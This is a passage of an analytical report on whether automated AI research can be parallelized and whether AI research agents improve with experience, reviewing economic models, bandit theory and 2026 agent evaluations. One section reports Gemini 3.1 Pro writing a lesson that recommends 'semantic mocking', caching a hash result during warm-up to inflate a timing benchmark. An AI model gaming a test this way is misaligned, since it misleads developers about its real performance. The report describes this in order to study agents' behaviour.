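Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

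He therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as a simulator accurate enough to replace tests on the factory floor, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Research effort counts only up to the limit this technology sets, and a developer can raise the limit by improving the technology.

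A round would be worth k^λ units of experience until k reaches a ceiling P, and P^λ after that. With P at 100 and λ at 0.5, a round is never worth more than 10 units. Ten rounds with a thousand copies would then reduce the cost to 23% of its starting value, compared with 16% without the ceiling. Ten thousand copies would also reduce it to 23%. If the number of copies kept growing under a fixed ceiling, a plot of cost against experiments would flatten out.

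Trammell describes two bottlenecks behind the ceiling. Experiments have serial depth, because a training run includes computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster technology makes each run shorter. The researchers also have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap and learning from one another's results. Serial depth limits how many rounds of experiments fit into a month, and coordination limits how many copies are useful in each round.

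Copies of one model may hit the second limit early because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. A standard formula from statistics shows how shared errors create a ceiling. If k copies each estimate whether an idea works, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

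k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. This can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at only 0.01, 10 copies count as 9.2, 100 count as 50, 1,000 count as 91, and 10,000 count as 99. A developer who compared one copy with ten would estimate λ at 0.96 and might think that parallel work loses almost nothing. Between 1,000 and 10,000 copies, the same calculation gives less than 0.04. Tests with a few copies can therefore miss the ceiling completely.

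How the ceiling moves decides what happens after automation, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the conventional model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

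A small extension of the idea production function quantifies these cases. Suppose the ceiling rises as A^p and limits research effort, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+pλ−1). Take φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.625, which make b × λ equal to 1.25, enough for acceleration in the conventional model. With p at 1, each doubling of algorithm quality raises the growth rate by 9%. With p at 0.9, it raises the rate by about 4%, and with p at 0.8, the rate stays constant. If p is below 0.8, progress slows down. A modest difference in how quickly coordination improves can thus change whether progress accelerates, and nobody has measured p.

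Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same context and share their experiment logs. He also believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit in the past than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, past growth rates contain little information about where the ceiling is, which makes his argument hard to refute with historical data and equally hard to turn into a forecast.

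He proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each population gets in a fixed period. It is hard to separate the losses from parallel work (λ above) from the losses caused by the problem getting harder as the agents make progress (part of b).

### Testing several designs at once

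Research managers faced a version of this choice long before AI. During the Second World War, the United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four into production. Scherer (2011) points out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a manager who had backed only the favourite could easily have chosen badly.

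In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer recounts the numerical example from Nelson (1961), *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, it is a poor design that needs $100 million and 50 months.

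| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three in series | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Nelson recommended building three at once. Scherer added the last row of the table, a strategy Nelson had left out, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is also poor. This strategy is the cheapest in the table and the slowest.

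In this example, the Air Force learns nothing from a failed prototype that would improve the next one, so the chance that the next one is good stays at 40%. The only benefit of working in series is that the Air Force can stop early, and it can get most of that benefit with a few rounds. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the manager wants a 95% chance of at least one success. Scherer found that the best plan over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects, stopping after a success. On average, the manager would run about 23 projects under this plan, compared with 60 if all of them ran in one round, about 34 under the best two-round plan, and 19 in a fully serial search.

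Scherer adds that running projects in series becomes more attractive when finishing one raises the chance that later ones succeed. This is the case that matters for research judgment, because an automated researcher runs experiments partly to choose the next ones better.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, include a simple form of such learning. Their engineer has a list of N candidate designs, exactly one of which is best, and a perfect test shows whether a candidate is the best one. Ruling out one candidate raises the probability of all the others. Each test costs c, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs d. The best number of rounds is

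1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d)

rounded down. (When the result is exactly a whole number, the last round is empty.) The engineer starts with the most likely candidates.

With 100 equally likely candidates and a delay per round that costs as much as ten tests, the formula gives five rounds, but the fifth is empty. The engineer should therefore test 40 candidates, then 30, 20 and 10. On average this takes 65 tests and two rounds, for a total cost equal to 85 tests. Testing everything at once costs as much as 110 tests, and testing one candidate at a time costs as much as 550 or more. If the list grows to 10,000 candidates, the best number of rounds rises only to about 45.

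Parallel work becomes more attractive when tests get cheaper, and serial work does when results arrive faster. Loch and colleagues observe that drug companies went from testing 5 to 10 compounds at a time to testing hundreds or thousands when the cost per compound fell sharply. An AI developer may therefore want its copies to run more experiments in parallel if it buys more chips, but more in series if it buys faster ones.

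The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. Loch and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their published article that noisy tests make parallel work less attractive, but in a 1999 manuscript they argue that noise makes it more attractive because an engineer learns less between rounds. This disagreement matters here because machine-learning experiments are often noisy.

The number of tests, and how many can run at once, also depends on how the parts of a design interact. If a door's latch and lock work independently, an engineer with three latches and two locks needs five tests, which can all run at the same time. If they interact, the engineer has six combinations to test. The gap widens quickly with more parts. Loch and colleagues repeat Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once faces 100^10 possibilities.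 If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500 tries, and ten thieves could work on a dial each. In a third kind of design, the engineer has to settle one part before testing the next, so extra engineers can't remove the wait.

### Bandits in batches

Doctors running a clinical trial have to treat patients while they are still finding out which treatment works. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A decision-maker has several options with unknown average rewards and tries one on each of T trials. Regret is the total reward lost compared with using the best option every time.

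In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues asked how much regret rises if the decision-maker sees results only M times, at the end of each batch. Their method for two treatments gives each to an equal number of patients in every batch until one is clearly better, and then gives that one to everyone. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average so far, because results from that batch come too late to use.

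They proved that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee grows as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

With unlimited rounds the regret grows as √T. The table shows how quickly the formula approaches that limit.

| Rounds | Exponent of T | Rough regret for 10,000 trials | Progress ratio of regret per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |
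| 2 | 2/3 | 464 | 79.4% |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 | 74.3% |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 | 72.4% |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 | 71.5% |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 100 | 70.7% |

The last column restates the theorem as an experience curve for the average loss per trial. The curve compares projects planned for different numbers of trials and doesn't follow one project over time. Here, limiting the number of rounds does change the slope. A decision-maker with two rounds is on a 79% curve and one with unlimited rounds is on a 71% curve, but five rounds remove almost all of the difference. Reaching the best rate over T trials takes about log₂(log T) rounds, which is 3 or 4 for 10,000 trials. Squaring the number of trials adds only one round.

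The rounds have to be the right size. In a three-round plan, the first two rounds together use only about a quarter of the trials. Rounds of equal size do much worse because the first one gives too many patients the inferior treatment. The guarantee also concerns the worst case. If one option is clearly better, a fully serial method finds it quickly, and matching it takes closer to log T rounds, or about nine for 10,000 trials.

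Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations, in which treatments differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, their five-round method beat a well-known algorithm that used roughly 50 rounds, although that algorithm generally had lower regret elsewhere. For a study that measures patients six months after treatment, the algorithm might have needed 56 rounds, or 28 years, compared with a year and a half for the batched method.

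Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result from two options to any fixed number. They also showed that letting the decision-maker use earlier results to set the size of later rounds hardly helps. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) extends the batched analysis to other kinds of bandit problem, including one in which rewards depend on features that the options share.

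This is a strong argument that λ can be close to 1 for some kinds of work by automated researchers. If the task is to choose the best of 20 settings for a training run, a thousand copies could learn nearly as much in four or five well-planned rounds as one copy would in thousands of serial experiments.

### Options that depend on earlier results

The batching theorems assume that the decision-maker knows all the options at the start and that their average rewards never change. Loch's engineer also has a complete list of candidates. Much research doesn't begin with such a list, because researchers see a surprising result, think of an experiment that nobody would have thought of before, and then think of another after running that one.

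Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and each step has 100 options, only one of which works. Researchers can't see the options for the next step until they have solved the current one. A single copy needs about 50 tries per step, or about 500 rounds in total. A hundred copies can try every option at once and finish in ten rounds, which is about 50 times as fast and corresponds to a λ of 0.85. A million copies would also need ten rounds, so the speedup reaches a ceiling of Trammell's kind at exactly 100 copies.

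If all the options were visible in advance and each step could be tested separately, a thousand copies would finish in one round. Both versions have the same number of steps and options, so λ depends on the research problem as well as the AI system. A λ value measured on tuning experiments may be far too high for open-ended research.

Developers can raise this ceiling if the copies can guess ahead. Suppose the copies know the options for later steps but can test a later step only in combination with the earlier ones. Ten thousand copies could try every pair of options for the next two steps and finish in five rounds. A million copies could try every combination for three steps and finish in four. Each hundredfold increase in copies adds just one step per round, so steps per round grow more slowly than k^λ for any λ above zero. Good judgment would help much more than extra copies. If the copies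 could narrow each step to its ten most promising options without losing the right one, ten thousand copies could cover four steps per round and finish in three rounds.

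## Controlled tests of whether AI research agents improve with experience

Several research groups tested AI agents in 2026, here meaning language models that write code, run it and decide what to do next. The groups gave agents the same problem twice, once with their earlier experience and once without. They did not retrain the models between tasks, so the experience was in the agent's context or in files.

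Such a comparison produces one number, the difference between the two runs, and two quite different patterns could lie behind it. An agent might get a head start, a one-off gain from having seen something similar before, after which more experience adds nothing. Or it might have a slope, with a further gain each time its experience doubles. In this invented example, both agents have a hit rate of 10% with no experience and 15% after one task:

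| Earlier tasks | Head start only | Slope (80% curve) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 15% | 23% |
| 16 | 15% | 37% |

A test that stops after one task can't distinguish an agent that will soon be far better from the others. Speed also complicates these tests, because an agent that finds the same answer in half the time has improved but may not have chosen better experiments.

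### Persistent and reset agents

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents streams of three to five related machine-learning tasks. The streams came from nine families. Three used artificial data, one required recovering a formula from noisy measurements, three involved forecasting electricity or traffic data, and two used tables of real data. The agent usually had 30 minutes per task to write code, test it on visible data, submit as many solutions as it liked and choose one as final.

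Every agent went through every stream twice. The persistent version kept its conversation, files and results from one task to the next, while the reset version began each task in a new session with an empty folder. Qin and colleagues gave the datasets neutral names so that neither version could recall a known solution. After each run, they scored all the submissions on hidden data and converted the scores to a common scale of 0 to 100.

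They compared the two versions on three measures:

- The first-solution score is the score of the first valid submission.
- The search score is the average, over the whole time limit, of the best score reached so far. It counts as zero until the first valid submission.
- The final score is the score of the solution the agent chose at the end.

With a time limit of B minutes, the search score is

search score = (1/B) × ∫ (best score so far at time t) dt, from t = 0 to B

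The table shows the persistent agent's average lead, in points, across 32 tasks. It leaves out the first task of each stream, when neither version has any experience. The last two columns are controls that recalculate the search gain.

| Agent | First solution | Search | Final solution | Search, same number of submissions | Search, clock starts at first valid solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
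| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | +6.5 | +6.6 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

Experience raised the search score of all five agents, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. Most of Sonnet's final gain came from two task families, formula recovery (+41.2) and energy forecasting (+18.5). Its average gain over the other seven was about 1.2 points.

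The smaller search gains are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the whole search gain of either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4. The other agents had only one pair of runs per stream.

The advantage also faded within each task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the persistent agents' best solution was on average 24.0 points ahead. Their lead fell to 15.7 points at halfway, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues varied the time limit for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the artificial streams, the search gain and final gain were smaller with longer limits. A head start would produce this pattern, because a reset agent with enough time can find most of what the persistent agent already knew.

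### Starting sooner

The search score is sensitive to how soon an agent first submits a solution. Suppose two agents run the same search and find the same solution, worth 75 points, and never improve on it. If one submits it after 9 minutes and the other after 18, their search scores are 52.5 and 30.

Kimi K3's results look very much like this. Its persistent version submitted its first valid solution after 9.5 minutes on average, compared with 18.7 for the reset version. A rough estimate of the gain from submitting earlier is the share of the time limit saved, multiplied by the reset agent's final score. For Kimi K3 this gives 22 points, close to the measured search gain of 21.3. The estimate is also within two points of the measured gain for each of the other four agents.

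The controls in the table support this explanation. One compares the two versions after equal numbers of valid submissions, and the other measures time from each agent's first valid solution. Only Sonnet 4.6 keeps a substantial lead under either control. When Qin and colleagues also subtracted the score of the first solution, to count only later improvement, the gain was negative for every agent.

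Comparing equal numbers of submissions is closest to what an experience curve for judgment requires, because it counts experiments rather than minutes. Qin and colleagues also report something close to a hit rate, the share of submissions after the first that beat the agent's previous best:

| Agent | With experience | Without experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 36.8% |
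| Kimi K3 | 34.8% | 25.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2% | 43.6% |

Experience raised this rate for two agents and lowered it for three. A better first solution is harder to beat, which may explain some of the decline. But Opus 5's first solution was only 1.3 points better with experience, which seems too little to explain its rate's fall from 44% to 30%. Sonnet 4.6 is the best candidate for improved judgment, since its rate rose even though it started from a much better solution. However, its total improvement after the first solution was almost the same in both versions (4.2 and 4.1 points).

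Much of what the persistent agents carried over was code. On one forecasting task, Sonnet recognised the structure of the previous problem and reused its whole training program, adjusting it to the new data and dropping a component that performed badly. Its first solution had an error of 0.53, while the reset version started at 0.62 and finished at 0.60. Dropping the weak component took some judgment, but most of the benefit came from having a program that already worked, much as the second shift at the car plant benefited from inheriting machines that the first shift had already adjusted.

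### Too few tasks for an exponent

On the artificial streams, every agent except Sonnet 4.6 had a larger search advantage on each later task than on the first. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that useful experience can accumulate. But the persistent agent has no experience to use on the first task, so a fixed benefit from having any prior experience would produce the same pattern. A larger advantage on the fifth task than on the second would be evidence that the benefit keeps growing with experience. Tasks in these streams also share a single table of input data, so an agent may be learning about that table rather than learning how to do research.

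In a more direct test, GPT-5.4 attempted the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. The error of its first solution was about 0.51 in a fresh run, 0.43 after two tasks, 0.39 after four and 0.40 after six. The error follows a 91% curve from two tasks to four, but doesn't improve from four to six. None of the three runs with earlier tasks ended with a better solution than the fresh run, and the run with six had a search score 31 points lower. Each length was run only once, so the pattern could reflect gradual improvement with experience, a head start that took a few tasks to develop, or chance.

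A stream of five tasks is too short to settle the matter. The second to fifth tasks follow one, two, three and four earlier ones, so experience doubles only twice. If each result scatters around the true curve by a standard deviation σ (on a logarithmic scale), the standard error of the fitted exponent is

standard error of b = σ / √(sum of (ln x − average of ln x)²)

When x is 1, 2, 3 and 4, the square root of the summed squared deviations of ln x is 1.04. If single tasks scatter by about 20%, the standard error of b is 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.38 in each direction. That is too wide to distinguish an agent on an 80% curve, where b is 0.32, from one that learned nothing. A three-task stream provides only two points, which a straight line always fits exactly. With a hundred tasks and the same scatter, the interval would shrink to about 0.04 in each direction.

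Pooling several short streams narrows the interval, but it helps only if the streams share one slope. The order of the tasks can also distort a fitted curve. One stream uses electricity data recorded every 15 minutes in its first and last tasks, and hourly data in the two between. Compared with the second task, the last has both more experience behind it and a more similar earlier task to draw on, so a fitted curve would mix the two effects. Qin and colleagues suggest streams of hundreds of tasks, or tasks that take ten hours each, as future work.

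### Erasing experience halfway through a task

Tests show a clearer benefit from the experience an agent gains within a single task. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models on 36 engineering and machine-learning tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts from a working but deliberately poor program. Each submission gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how it compares with that program and an expert's solution.

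To measure the value of experience, Li and colleagues stopped each run near its midpoint and made two copies of the agent's current program. The agent continued on one copy with everything it had learned, and they restarted it on the other with its context, notes and code comments erased. They compared only the next version each agent saved, because a fresh agent might later rediscover what it had lost.

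The average gain from experience over 32 tasks ranged from −0.013 for Kimi K2.7 Code to +0.145 for LongCat 2.0. For every model, experience helped on more tasks than it hurt. Kimi improved on 17 tasks and got worse on 10, but its average gain was negative because a few unfinished versions scored zero.

Both agents start from the same program, so this design avoids confusing a better product with a better researcher, a problem that affects most experience curves. But it doesn't fully separate choosing an experiment from carrying it out. In a sorting task, memory improved GPT-5.5's choice of experiment. The version with memory avoided a method it had already found to be slow, while the version without memory went straight back to it. But in a task about speeding up part of a language model, both versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same plan, and the experienced one won because it already had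 the finely tuned code.

The stronger models generally gained less. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall results, had the smallest positive gain (+0.036). Qin and colleagues also found that, within model families, the stronger model gained less in its first and final solutions. This fits the Bayesian learning model of Jovanovic and Nyarko, in which better initial knowledge leaves less to learn. If the pattern holds, head starts may shrink as AI models improve, although the slope in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model would not change.

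Li and colleagues erased experience only once per run, so the result is again a single difference. The same method could measure a slope if they erased experience after 5, 10, 20 and 40 attempts and plotted the gain against the number of attempts. They cite closely related concurrent work on EdgeBench, a benchmark for studying scaling laws in learning from environments.

### A library of results and small pilots

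An agent can also use experience within a task without keeping a full history. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that explicitly decides whether an experiment is worth running. After each experiment, it records what it tried and what happened, then writes a short lesson on when the finding applies, what the evidence supports and how the finding should affect later spending.

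When the system considers a new direction, it first looks up relevant lessons. If they settle the question, it pursues, revises or rejects the direction without further tests. If they don't, it identifies what is missing, runs a pilot experiment of at most 120 seconds to fill the gap, and adds the result to the library too.

On 25 machine-learning research topics, the full system scored 0.674 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.596 for the best existing system in the comparison. It used 11.4% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

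| Version | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.674 |
| Records kept, written lessons removed | 0.649 |
| No pilot experiments | 0.565 |
| No library | 0.506 |

The library seems to matter most, but the last figure probably overstates its value. Without a library the system does much worse than the best existing system, so removing the library may break a design that depends on it. The score for writing code, which has little to do with choosing experiments, also fell from 0.911 to 0.671. A language model did all the scoring, and half of the overall score depended on whether the conclusions matched the results.

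The library starts empty on every topic, so the experiment does not test whether experience from earlier projects helps. Wei and colleagues also do not report how the system's decisions changed as the library grew. The system may have become better at rejecting bad ideas, or it may have rejected good and bad ones alike and saved tokens by running fewer experiments. Running a sample of the rejected directions and counting how many worked would have measured its judgment.

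### Lessons carried to new tasks

To measure how much experience on one task helps with another, Li and colleagues chose one source task from each of four categories. Each model wrote a page or two of lessons from its best run on each source task. New sessions of the same model then attempted 19 other tasks in those categories, three times each, with access to the lessons but not the original files.

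The average change in score ranged from −0.021 for LongCat 2.0 to +0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 gained 0.063 and GLM-5.2 gained 0.040, while Opus 4.7 hardly changed (+0.001) and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.017. These gains come from a single source task, so they can show an initial benefit from experience but not how performance changes as experience accumulates.

DeepSeek's large gain probably came from avoiding complete failures. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores to an average of 0.41 would account for the whole gain. The lessons emphasised checking constraints, verifying results and going back to an earlier version when a change failed. These habits help an agent finish an experiment properly more than they help it choose which experiment to run.

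Some lessons did concern the choice of experiments. In one source task, DeepSeek had to select training examples that would make a small model better at following instructions. It tested each selection on 50 questions, and an early selection scored 0.52 against a baseline of 0.48. DeepSeek spent about six more rounds trying to match or beat that result before it realised that the standard error was 0.07. A test with 541 questions showed that all the training had made the model worse. DeepSeek's lesson was to measure the noise in a test before designing the next round. When it was later given its lessons from this task for an unrelated problem about serving a language model online, its average score on that problem rose by 0.26.

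Li and colleagues also gave three of the models access to the complete files from the source task instead of the written summary. The summary raised their average score by 0.035, while the files lowered it by 0.007. But in Wei and colleagues' system, raw records without lessons did almost as well as the full version. This may be because Wei's records came from the same topic, where details are likely to remain relevant, while an agent on a new task has to separate general lessons from details that no longer apply.

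Li and colleagues then exchanged lessons between two models:

| Model attempting the task | Change with its own lessons | Change with the other model's lessons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | −0.012 |
| LongCat 2.0 | −0.021 | −0.049 |

GLM and LongCat each did better with their own lessons than with each other's, even though GLM is the stronger model and might be expected to write better ones. LongCat still did worse with its own lessons than with none. With just two models, the finding is tentative. If it holds more widely, pooling lessons may work better among copies of one model than among different models. The main experiment already pooled lessons between copies in a simple way, since one session wrote the lessons and three new sessions per task used them.

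Qin and colleagues tested whether the content of such notes matters. Agents wrote cards summarising earlier experiments, including the evidence, the recommended action and the conditions under which that action might fail. In the energy-forecasting stream, new sessions received cards from earlier tasks in that stream, cards from an unrelated stream, or no cards.

Three of the four agents produced first solutions that scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with relevant cards than with unrelated ones, but their search scores were lower. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution 2.9 points worse and the search score 25.6 points higher. The relevance of the cards made little difference to the final solutions. Compared with no cards, Sonnet gained 14.7 points with relevant cards and 14.9 with unrelated ones, while GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 with relevant cards and 4.8 with unrelated ones.

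Unrelated cards could help if most of the benefit comes from general advice, such as how to test a forecast on later dates. Some of the unrelated cards did come from other forecasting problems. If so, the agents were carrying over general research judgment rather than specialised judgment. The result may also be due to chance, because the averages cover only four tasks and the runs without cards were separate single runs.

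### Anchoring and misapplied lessons

In several tests, experience made an agent worse. One common reason was anchoring, where an agent stays too close to an earlier idea. Sonnet 4.6 once received 21 cards, some of which described a task with nearly the same data and named the best known type of model. It produced a valid solution after 9.2 minutes but searched little beyond that type. With 21 unrelated cards, it took 21.4 minutes to reach a valid solution, but it explored more widely and ended with a lower error (0.543 against 0.588). With no cards, the error was 0.538.

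The outcome was different when GPT checked a card's advice against the new data. The advice in its cards was to build a forecast around a pattern that repeated every 96 steps. GPT found that the strongest simple pattern in the new solar data repeated about every 288 steps, and it changed the forecast to match. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for a session with unrelated cards. By the end, the errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

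Agents also drew firm conclusions from weak evidence. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek tried the stronger of two algorithms once, implemented it badly, measured it as slow and abandoned it. DeepSeek remembered the algorithm itself as slow, so the version that kept this memory stayed with the weaker one. The version without memory tried the stronger algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the version with memory.

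A sound lesson can also hurt performance when an agent applies it too widely. Opus 5 missed a deadline because it started a large set of tests before saving any valid solution, and it concluded that it should always save something within three minutes. On a later task, it followed this rule and made only two valid submissions, while the reset version made eight and got a better result (0.998 against 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect). Other programs were competing for the same computer, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. In Li and colleagues' study, Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse, which had worked on the task it learned from. Most inputs in the new task never repeated, so the stored results were useless.

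In one of its lessons, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a way of cheating that it called "semantic mocking". On a task about speeding up a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, it saved the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620 without any real improvement. Across all 19 tasks, its best-of-three score rose by 0.003 on average, but without the hash task it would have fallen by about 0.03. A developer who plotted the average scores would see steady performance and miss that the agent had become worse at the work while learning to exploit the test.

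Misleading feedback led to worse results even when the agent carried over sensible ideas. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its earlier forecasting program and within five minutes had a good solution, with an error of 0.545 on the hidden data. As it kept refining the program, its error on the visible data fell from 0.453 to 0.417, but the version it finally chose had an error of 1.049 on the hidden data. Agents in this position get quick feedback that rewards the wrong thing, so they don't meet one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition.

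These failures matter more for an automated laboratory than for a single agent. A human researcher with a mistaken belief wastes some of their own time, but if a thousand copies of an agent read the same file of lessons, they may all avoid an algorithm that one copy tested badly, so none of them gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Qin and colleagues recommend that agents record the conditions under which a lesson applies and revise it when new evidence arrives.

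### Choosing among their own proposals

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked agents to state in advance which experiments were worth running and then checked all of them, which none of the studies above did. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. Each model did this twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several instances. Before any experiment ran, the agent ranked its five proposals and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold it had set.

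Separate agents then attempted all 415 proposals, regardless of rank. Three language models judged the results, and two further judges assessed novelty. Together they considered 194 proposals sound, valuable and new. Reviewers found that only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of.

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed, so they could predict results to some extent. But a new session of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five proposals, did about equally well. The agent that designed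 the experiments had also searched the literature and, in most cases, read the code, but this didn't measurably improve its forecasts.

The agents were less impressive at choosing among their proposals. The judges valued an agent's top-ranked proposal most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the proposal the agent wrote first was the most valued almost as often, only 3 percentage points less (95% confidence interval for the difference −8 to 15). The top-ranked proposal was also no more likely than a random one to be sound, valuable and new.

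Agents tended to prefer safe experiments. Their top choice passed its threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their bottom choice. The proposals they wrote first were also the most obvious. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix. Running those eight proposals in parallel would provide little more information than running one.

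*rTaste* measures judgment much more directly than the tests of persistent agents do, but only at one level of experience, so it can't show how judgment changes with experience. Its other main weakness is that all the labels came from three language models, which judged value after seeing the outcomes. Two of the three were also among the models being tested.

The design could measure a slope without becoming much larger. If the 38% rate followed an 80% curve, one doubling of experience would raise it to about 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need around 420 sets of five proposals from each version of an agent. If one version had four times as much experience as the other, the rate would rise to about 59%, and 80 sets from each would be enough. Kanke collected 83 sets in total, at an average cost of $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team.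 Paying for such a test is a minor obstacle compared with giving an agent enough relevant experience to double it several times.

Choosing better among candidate solutions does seem to improve an agent's results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a language model to a research agent to predict which of its candidate solutions was most promising. The agent's average score on a benchmark of machine-learning research rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the added model could also run small pilot experiments. Both this result and Wei and colleagues' comparison suggest that a small test just before the decision can make up for some missing judgment.

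### Training on experiment records

A developer could also train a model on the records of its own experiments, so that its weights store what it learns. None of the experiments described so far did this, and Foster and colleagues also kept their models' weights fixed.

Kanke cites two studies that come closer, but only as related work. Vasu and colleagues (2025) ran every candidate experiment and used the results to train a model that scores hypotheses. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si and colleagues (2026) had a system learn from large batches of ideas it had carried out. Kanke does not report whether either system's choices kept improving as the number of records grew.

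An agent that runs only the experiments it chooses gets no results from the others, a problem that running every candidate avoids. If it wrongly predicts that a certain kind of idea will fail, it will stop testing that kind, and training on its records will reinforce the error. A developer could reduce this risk by also running a random sample of the rejected candidates. Those results would also let the developer measure how the hit rate changes with experience. The developer could save versions of the model after training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 records, have each choose from the same new candidates, and see whether the hit rate rises with every doubling or only with the first.

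## Long runs and parallel teams: results against the number of experiments

The agents in those tests rarely had more than a few dozen attempts at a problem. Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, produces much longer records. In it, one AI agent repeatedly edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. The agent keeps each change that improves the score and discards the others. One graphics processor (GPU) runs about ten experiments an hour.

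The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it was not trained on. Lower is better, and the original script scores just under 1.

### The share of changes an agent keeps

VibeCodeHQ, a blog, gives counts for two of Karpathy's runs, and Fortune (2026) reports a third that lasted two days. The software company Red Hat (2026) repeated the exercise on its own machines and lowered the model's loss by 2.3%. The last column shows what a blind search would keep, as explained below.

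| Run | Experiments | Kept | Share kept | Kept by a blind search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy, one GPU | 83 | 15 | 18% | 19 |
| Red Hat | 198 | 29 | 15% | 26 |
| Karpathy, eight GPUs | 276 | 29 | 11% | 29 |
| Karpathy, two days | about 700 | about 20 | 3% | 38 |

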